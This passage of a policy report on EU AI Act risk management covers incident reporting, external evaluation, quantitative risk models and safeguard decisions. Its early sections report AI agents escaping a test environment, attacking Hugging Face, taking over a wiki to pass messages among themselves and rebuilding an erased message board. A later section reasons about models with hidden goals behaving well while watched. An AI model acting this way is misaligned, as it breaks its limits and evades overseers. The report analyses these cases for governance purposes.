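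The incident is also evidence about loss of control. No human directed the attack, and some agents joined in after writing that it was probably outside their task. But they were pursuing a better test score, and OpenAI could still shut the runs down once it noticed. The incident supports putting temporary loss of control in scope, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would try to escape human control permanently.

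Other cases make it harder to dismiss the attack as a fluke. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

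Monitoring under Measure 3.5 starts only when a model reaches the market, so it would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### How incidents go missing

An incident enters the record only if someone notices it, understands it and reports it. OpenAI staff noticed one incident but failed to understand it. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

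Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. According to The Next Web, the takeover caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

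Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). It is unclear which rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future incidents may not be.

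The case for reporting is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, notes that this model was already available in Europe. The exemption would be a much more serious obstacle if only the unreleased model had been involved. Signatories also have reason to report because Commitment 9 covers a model's whole life, including development.

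Casper and colleagues' warning that companies choose what to disclose applies even to unusually open disclosures like OpenAI's. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes. METR adds that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. Selective disclosure could also exaggerate a danger, since a company can publicise a dramatic incident to show how capable its model is.

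Incidents can also be attributed to the wrong cause. Without OpenAI's records, researchers might have mistaken the attack for a crime committed with a stolen or downloaded model and counted it as evidence of misuse instead of loss of control. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider has records that could correct the mistake.

Finally, databases can count the same event more than once. The OECD's incident monitor, which classifies incidents from news articles, has at least three entries arising from the Hugging Face attack: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). A count of entries would therefore include at least three incidents. The second entry mentions four other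 platforms, so a count of victims would be at least five.

### Why a count is not a rate

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how likely a model is to cause one. That also requires the number of uses, and usually an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Suppose two providers publish their figures for a year:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
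| Uses | 60 million | 5 million |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of incidents that get reported | 60% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents in total | 20 | 30 |
| Estimated incidents per million uses | 0.33 | 6 |

Model A looks four times as dangerous as model B if only reported incidents are counted. After dividing by the number of uses, model B looks three times as dangerous as model A, and after also allowing for unreported incidents, 18 times. Outsiders rarely know the number of uses, and nobody knows what share of incidents get reported. A provider that improves its monitoring will report more incidents, even if its model has become safer.

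The participation rate also depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and if the total was 20,000, 3.5% took part. Because the agents recruited one another, the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones for estimating a rate, so neither figure predicts what the next agent would do.

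One event gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. If a provider sees exactly one such attack in a year, and attacks occur independently, the 95% interval for the expected number per year runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The provider could not tell whether to expect such an attack once in 40 years or every few months.

A single confirmed incident can be enough for scoping, because it proves that a route to harm exists. The provider must later estimate the probability of that harm, which is harder to do from one incident.

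### What the AI Office has asked for

Until August 2026, the Commission depended largely on what companies chose to offer. Sharecast News (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was volunteering access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings.

That changed with the formal requests of 24 August, which included extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv what these questions covered (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how providers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Not every provider received these questions. If a provider does not answer,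 the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

These questions are mostly about process, so the answers will show whether a provider has a monitoring system. But even a good description of the system doesn't establish that it catches incidents. The AI Office could test whether it does by asking how many incidents the system found before an outsider did, and how many uses it covered.

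According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, Mätzler reports, which may bring in cases that providers miss or prefer not to mention.

If documents do not settle a question, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, but it has limited capacity to do so. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, close to the 38 that Soares reported for the AI safety team. METR's investigation took three people six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 in computing credits, and it covered roughly one week of one incident. A unit of 36 could repeat that work a few times a year but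 could not examine every model in depth.

### Evaluators from outside and inside

The AI Office can appoint independent experts, and the Code requires providers to use external evaluators in many cases, so it matters who qualifies. On 15 July 2026, the office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports positive feedback along with questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and commented on its criteria for financial and managerial independence.

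METR's investigation shows why financial independence is hard to score. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI gave it the $400,000 in computing credits, and METR could hardly have done the work without them. A rule that disqualified anyone who accepted such credits would exclude many capable evaluators, unless the AI Office or another public body paid for the computation.

The office is now considering a closer form of inspection called "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, defines this as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. Embedded evaluators could examine unreleased models and internal incident records, which ordinary external testers rarely see. They might have noticed that the warning signs from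 May had not reached the managers who dealt with the July outage.

The workshop will discuss how much access evaluators should get, what they may publish, and when a provider may delay or redact their findings. METR's experience suggests that the length of access matters a lot. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. If they had been limited to two days, they would have published a less complete account.

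Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to avoid offending it. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

### Comparing one provider with another

Better access to each company would not by itself make the companies' results comparable. In its October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI found that biological evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. One provider might compare novices using its model with novices who have only the internet, while another compares its model's answers with those of experts. Both could report that their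 model "exceeds the baseline" but mean different things by it.

GovAI also found that evaluations concentrate on the standard public version of a model and cover trusted access programmes less consistently. These programmes give approved users a version with different restrictions, so its biological risk may also differ. GovAI's recommendations include evaluating these programmes separately and reporting uplift in a standard format.

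Martino Lena identifies a less visible obstacle, which is that providers can score refusals differently. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes because the model might have been able to do the tasks but unwilling. This is a cautious choice, but another provider could reasonably choose differently, so two providers could report different scores for identical models. For example, a model that completes 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 20 would score 80% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 71% if the provider leaves them out.

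She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers could still choose freely but would have to disclose and explain each choice. The office could then see which companies differ from the rest and ask them why.

The Code already covers part of this. In a Model Report, the provider must explain how it scored each relevant evaluation and brought out the model's abilities, and must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can also request records of key decisions. A common list would mainly help the Office find the same decision in every report. But disclosure would make the scores comparable only if providers also published enough detail to recalculate them. In the example, reporting completions, refusals and failures separately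 would be enough.

### The case for leaving providers some discretion

Providers have good reasons to resist full disclosure and a single prescribed method. An attacker can learn from a detailed biological or cyber test which steps are difficult and how to overcome them. Published test items can also leak into training data and make later scores meaningless. Disclosure can expose trade secrets as well. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from its models' chains of thought to protect intellectual property, and some figures are missing from METR's report for the same reason.

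The methods are also immature. If the AI Office had required one standard cyber test in early 2026, it might have been too easy for the best models by the end of the year. A fixed test would also give providers a target to train for, and could discourage them from developing a better one. The Code therefore encourages providers to find more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety.

Security and trade secrets are reasons to keep information from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential. The Code already requires signatories to give the office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions. Testing methods are still immature, which is a reason to let providers choose their own tests. But it also makes a common reporting format more useful, because researchers can find out which method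 works best only by comparing results. The AI Office could also ask every provider to run one small shared test alongside its own tests, and could replace the shared test whenever the best models begin to score near the maximum.

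## Risk models, forecasts and expert estimates

Tests, trials and monitoring give a provider separate findings that do not by themselves show how large a risk is. The provider may know that its model completes most attacks on a simulated network, that novices who use it write better plans, and that one serious incident happened last year. To turn these findings into the estimate of probability and severity that the Code requires, the provider builds a risk model and uses expert judgement where evidence is missing.

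### What the Code asks for

A provider starts with the scenarios it writes under Measure 2.2. Under Measure 3.1, it gathers "model-independent information", meaning facts that don't depend on which AI model it is assessing, such as how many ransomware gangs exist. The European Commission's text suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of trends in computing, panels of experts, and interviews with people the models may affect. The provider's risk model under Measure 3.3 must build on the scenarios, and its risk estimate under Measure 3.4 may be in words or numbers.

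Both modelling and estimation must be at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise calls the practice nascent compared with that in other safety-critical industries. The AI Office would therefore find it hard to show that a provider's method fell short of the state of the art.

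The estimate also has limited weight in the final decision, because a provider may define its systemic risk tiers without risk estimates. But the provider must justify why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it can hardly do that without a risk model, because a tier such as "can take over a small company's network" is arbitrary until someone works out how much damage would follow.

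### A ransomware model, step by step

The most detailed published example comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method. In the one they document most fully, a gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a small company through an application that faces the internet. The gang steals the company's files, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The calculation multiplies four factors:

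annual damage = gangs × attacks per gang per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Each of these numbers mixes data with judgement. The damage is $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Security firms' averages for recent ransom payments ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, and in one survey 56% of victims had paid. The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, from getting in to encrypting the data, since a failure at any step ends the attack. Murray and colleagues put the chance of collecting files at 90%, for example, because small companies seldom watch for it.

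They then checked whether the results made sense. The figures imply that each gang takes $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. Scaled up to everyone who carries out such attacks, they imply about $600 million in ransoms a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had 50 values to estimate.

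Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. Their answers were not always careful. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same value for every task.

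The human experts covered only this scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different invented backgrounds. Where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

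In the last step, a computer simulation draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times, choosing an expert at random each time. The table shows the results for the simulated experts, assuming attackers have the best AI of late 2025.

| Factor | Best estimate without AI | With AI: 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | Width of range |
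|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16-fold |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8-fold |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34-fold |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.84m | 7-fold |
| Annual damage, including ransoms | $102m | $8.8m | $103m | $1,749m | 199-fold |

The two figures in the third row are not comparable, so they don't show that AI makes attacks less likely to succeed. The 6.4% for attackers without AI comes from multiplying the best guess for each step. Doing the same with the most likely values for attackers with AI gives about 11%. The 1.6% is the peak of the simulated distribution, which is lower because several steps might be much harder than the experts' best guess. A provider could report either 11% or 1.6% from the same expert answers, so a Model Report should explain how the provider calculated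 its estimate.

AI raised the average damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the average in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues add that the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the average. The apparent decrease may therefore be partly an artefact of the method.

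The link between benchmarks and real attacks is the weakest part of the risk model. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for instance, so the experts used Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom payments, because it includes encryption tasks. The model also assumes that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated, because the AI of late 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, while the best models of late 2026 can take over a hardened network by themselves.

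### How uncertainty multiplies

Even careful work can produce a 199-fold range when it multiplies a few moderately uncertain numbers. Suppose a risk model has three factors, and the provider is 90% sure that each lies within a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 gangs. Multiplying the three lowest values together, and then the three highest, gives a 1,000-fold range. That is too wide, because all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

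If the factors are independent and log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the variances of the logarithms add up. A tenfold range has a width of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so:

width of the product = 10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^1.73 ≈ 54

The product therefore has a 90% range of about 54-fold. With four such factors the range would be 100-fold, and with ten about 1,450-fold. For the ransomware model, combining the widths of the first four rows of the table by the same rule gives 10^√(1.19² + 0.92² + 1.54² + 0.82²), or about 200-fold, which is close to the simulated range of 199-fold.

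Factors are often not independent, since an expert who thinks AI is overrated will probably give low values for all of them. If the logarithms of the three factors have a correlation of 0.5, the range grows from 54-fold to about 280-fold. Murray and colleagues therefore draw all the values in each round from a single expert.

Better evidence about one factor can still leave the product of all three highly uncertain. If a large trial narrowed one factor from a tenfold range to a twofold range, the range for the product would still be about 28-fold.

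### When a wide range is good enough

Suppose the provider's middle estimate is €10 million of damage a year, with the 54-fold range around it, from €1.4 million to €73 million. Whether that is precise enough depends on where the limit of acceptable risk lies:

| Limit on annual damage | Chance that the true value is higher | Is the question settled? |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | Less than 0.01% | Yes |
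| €100 million | 3% | Probably |
| €20 million | 28% | No |

If the limit is €20 million, the answer also depends on which figure the provider compares with it. The middle estimate of €10 million is well below the limit, but the average, which is the expected damage, is about €21 million because the high values raise it. The Code does not specify which figure to use. The average may also be too low, since Murray and colleagues warn that damage from cyberattacks probably has a fatter tail than this distribution, with rare catastrophes that experts find hard to allow for.

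An estimate of how much a new AI adds to the risk can be much more certain than an estimate of the total risk, because any error in the number of gangs without AI affects both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* makes such a comparison for malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered a world in which AI made it widely possible to write the exploits such worms need. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimates of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

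Those totals are very uncertain, but the study also identified the main obstacle for attackers, which is writing an exploit that works against widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. A provider can test whether a model can write such an exploit even if the dollar figures are wrong by a factor of ten.

### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

Ransomware gangs attack often enough to leave statistics, but nobody has used AI to start an epidemic. For a risk like this, researchers mostly have to ask people what they expect. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, did so for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The question was how likely it is that humans will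 cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
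| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

An increase in the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. The last two rows imply that AI safeguards, combined with a legal duty on other companies to check who orders genetic material, would remove about 90% of the added risk. An AI provider therefore could not claim all of that reduction for its own safeguards.

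The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts estimated a slightly lower risk if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza than if it scored well on a written test, though the first seems far more dangerous. A troubleshooting aid might also help trained scientists, which could explain part of this result. The experts may also have answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

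Most of the experts surveyed thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Within months, in April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

Forecasters in the institute's next survey erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest off at 40%.

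Together, the two surveys suggest that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work. These errors may partly offset each other in an estimate of total risk, but a provider could not rely on that. They also show that a biological risk model most needs evidence on how test scores translate into practical help.

The second panel also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, using a slightly broader definition. AI had matched the virologists by the time this panel was asked, so the first panel's conditional forecast would suggest a figure near 1.5%. The second panel's median estimate was 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second may have known more about what the test measures. Still, a provider that had used 1.5% in its risk assessment would have had a figure five times the newer estimate.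 The middle half of the second panel's answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

After learning the trial's results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median estimate modestly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They also said in advance how the results of a repeat trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI, against 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. Answers like these can help a provider decide which experiments to fund.

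### The dispute over numerical probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that estimates of AI catastrophe have no past data to calibrate them applies fully to the epidemic figures. A forecaster who gives many events a 10% chance is well calibrated if about one in ten of them happens. Nobody can run that check on a yearly risk of 0.3% or 1.5%. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to give reasonable grounds for rejecting the 1.5% figure, since a gap that long would have about a 5% chance at that risk (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Putting a number on a guess can also make it look like a measurement, and a minister who remembers the 1.5% may forget the 200-fold disagreement behind such figures.

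The usual reply is that a verbal label depends on the same judgement but hides it. If one provider expects a disaster every 50 years and another every 5,000, and both write "low" in their Model Reports, the AI Office cannot tell that their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. A critic with police data can dispute the figure of 200 attacks per gang more easily than a rating of "moderate".

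This reply is right about labels, but it does not show that the numbers are accurate. The case for numbers is strongest when a risk model has parts that someone can check, such as ransom payments or how often novices succeed in a laboratory, and weakest when the number is a single probability of an unprecedented event. Splitting a risk into many parts does not guarantee a better total, because each part can add an error.

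*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, asking each to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore give 70 points to "minor" and still register concern about catastrophe by giving 2 to "catastrophic", which a single rating of "minor" would omit.

Much of the objection does not apply to forecasts about AI capabilities, because they can be checked within a year or two. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions. If the AI Office kept these forecasts and compared them with what happened, it would learn which providers tend to misjudge when their models will reach higher tiers.

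### What nuclear safety can and cannot teach

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. Jackson and colleagues trace the modern approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of all cooling, and traces it back to the component faults that could cause it. Engineers then put a probability on each branch and combine the probabilities.

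The method depends on finding faults that affect several components at once. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps that each fail one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900, which is 11 times as high. The same problem arises with AI-assisted cyberattacks, because a more capable model may improve the attacker's chances at every step. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by making the chance of success at each step depend on the benchmark score and on success at the previous step.

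*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully relies on expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. So an estimate is not worthless merely because it rests partly on expert judgement.

Experts have a different basis for judging general-purpose AI models than for judging reactors. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical method assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which suits a machine with known parts. A general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its errors can be hard to spot. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, and mechanical faults are not deliberate, whereas attackers look for ways around safety systems. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe an adaptation that produces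 bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and requires assessors to record every assumption. Murray and colleagues add that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to refine their methods, much longer than any AI model stays on the market.

### Loss of control

Estimates are hardest to make for loss of control, which the Code defines as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes that such scenarios are unprecedented by definition, so early estimates must rely heavily on experts. Breaking the risk into parts, as in the ransomware model, shows where the evidence runs out:

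| Part of the route to harm | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts against its developers' wishes | Laboratory tests, and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack | How often it would do so in ordinary use, and whether it would aim for lasting control |
| It can get round technical controls | Cyber ranges and tests of autonomy | Performance against people who are watching |
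| People fail to stop it in time | A few incidents, in which people did regain control | Any case in which they did not |
| The loss is lasting and does great damage | Theory | Any example |

A laboratory demonstration, such as a model resisting shutdown in a staged test, shows that a behaviour is possible. But the researchers chose the situation, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

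A clean record is also weaker evidence against hidden goals in AI models than against other risks. Failed ransomware attacks are largely separate events, so a thousand of them help predict the next. Uses of an AI model are less independent, because all its copies share the same tendencies. If a model had a hidden goal, it would have reason to behave well as long as it expected someone to stop it. A million uneventful uses would then mainly show that it had not yet had a good opportunity to pursue that goal. Estimates of how likely such a goal is depend mostly on theories of how training shapes a model, and experts disagree deeply about those theories.

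One such factor can account for most of the uncertainty in an estimate. Suppose experts disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the chance that a model has a lasting goal of this kind, while two other factors are each known to within a factor of ten. The combined range is 10^√(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 2,070-fold. Even if researchers measured the other two factors perfectly, the range would still be 1,000-fold. Further tests of the model's capabilities would barely narrow the range, and any realistic limit on acceptable risk would probably fall within it.

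A provider can still make a useful argument without estimating the total risk. Its tiers for loss of control refer to capabilities, for which the evidence is strongest. If good tests show that a model cannot get around its controls, the provider does not need to know whether the model would try. This argument would be much harder to make for a model that can take over a hardened network without help. The provider would then have to rely on evidence about the model's tendencies, which is the weakest kind.

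## Choosing mitigations when the evidence is uncertain

A provider that has finished its risk model still has to decide whether to release the AI model and which safeguards to add, even if the high end of its risk estimate is 200 times the low end. Commitment 4 of the Code governs that decision.

### From a test result to a decision

The provider writes its decision rule in its Safety and Security Framework. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the tiers for each specified risk must include at least one that the model has not reached, so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. In the framework, the provider also outlines the safeguards for each tier and explains why following the rule keeps the risk acceptable.

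The provider must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The provider may already have seen the test results by then, so the Code only weakly prevents it from adjusting a risk tier to fit them. But if the provider updates an existing framework, it must record the change and the reason in a changelog.

The provider judges each risk separately and then the overall risk, since several risks that are each barely acceptable could be unacceptable together. The rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk covers development and use as well as release, which matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

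A trial by Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached a tier. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. Anthropic's risk report from early 2026 gives a threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70%.

| Model | Average score | Ratio to control group | Ratio at either end of the error range |
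|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Opus 4 fell below the threshold, but its error range extended above the threshold. Sonnet 4 was clearly below. The last column does not include the error in the control group's score, and including it would widen both ranges.

### Sizing the margin when the error is unknown

The safety margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, errors in the assessment and failures of the safeguards, and the ± figures cover only part of this.

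A provider can base its allowance for change on how often it must update its Model Report. For its most capable models, this is normally every six months, so the safety margin should cover any capabilities users could add in that period with better tools or more computation.

Errors in the assessment are harder to bound, because a provider doesn't know what its testers failed to elicit. It can estimate them from the errors in its past assessments. If the next assessment resembles *n* earlier ones, the chance that its error will exceed all of theirs is 1/(*n* + 1). With nine past assessments, a margin as large as the worst past error would be too small about 10% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take 19 past assessments. Few providers can have that many comparable assessments, and a model that is better at recognising tests than its predecessors may produce a larger error than any of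 them.

The provider then has to combine the allowances. Suppose it adds invented allowances of 10 points for poor elicitation and 8 for later improvement to Sonnet 4's 11 points of measured error. The total margin is 29 points, so a model would have to score below 41% to stay under the 70% threshold. If the errors are independent, the provider can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of 17 points and a limit of 53%. Sonnet 4, at 42%, would fail by the first method but pass comfortably by the second. Simple addition is probably the better choice because users may later discover a technique that the testers missed, so the errors may not be independent.

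If a provider has no basis for estimating the error, it can't defend any particular margin, but it can still put the burden of proof on the claim that the risk is low. Anthropic's policy did this in 2025. According to the company's announcement of the Opus 4 decision, the policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

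### What a safeguard is worth

A simple calculation shows how much precision the decision needs. A safeguard costs 1 unit a year and averts half of a loss of 200 units. If *p* is the yearly probability of the hazard, the safeguard is worth having when:

*p* × ½ × 200 > 1, so *p* > 1%

| Probability of the hazard | Expected loss averted | Gain after paying for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
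| 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | +4 |

If the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.2% to 5%, the measurement does not determine whether to adopt the safeguard. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1%, the break-even point. But adopting a needless safeguard wastes at most 0.8 units, while omitting a useful one forgoes up to 4. If only the two extremes were possible, the provider should adopt the safeguard unless it thought the low figure was more than five times as likely as the high one.

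The result also depends on whose losses count. A provider pays for the safeguard, while most of the damage falls on other people. If the provider expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, its private break-even point would be 10%, above the whole range, and it would do nothing. The AI Office therefore has reason to ask which losses a provider counted.

A further test is valuable only if it could change the decision. If 0.2% and 5% are equally likely, adopting the safeguard straight away has an expected gain of 1.6 units. A perfect test would let the provider adopt the safeguard only when the hazard is high, which raises the expected gain to 2 units, so the test is worth 0.4 units.

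| Accuracy of the test | Hazard probability after a reassuring result | Decision after that result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.16% | Adopt anyway | 0 |
| 90% | 0.68% | Do not adopt | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.2% | Do not adopt | 0.4 |

The 80% test is informative, but the provider would adopt the safeguard whatever the result, so it should not pay for the test.

If the test takes six months and the model is on the market without the safeguard in the meantime, the provider also gives up half of the 1.6 units, or 0.8, which is twice what even a perfect test is worth. The provider should adopt the safeguard first, run the test with it in place, and remove it if the result is reassuring.

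When harm is irreversible, a provider can sometimes choose without a better estimate of its probability. If the damage lasts ten years instead of one, the loss is 2,000 units and the break-even probability falls to 0.1%. The whole range from 0.2% to 5% lies above that, so the provider should adopt the safeguard. If monitoring would catch the harm early and limit the loss to 20 units, the break-even probability rises to 10% and the whole range lies below it. Finding out how quickly someone could stop a harm may therefore be more useful than another estimate of how likely it is.

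This reasoning would justify almost any mitigation if taken far enough. With a loss of 200 million units, the break-even probability is one in 100 million, and no test could show that a hazard is less likely than that. The precautionary principle limits this reasoning by requiring scientific support for the route to harm before the size of the loss can count.

### Precautionary safeguards since 2025

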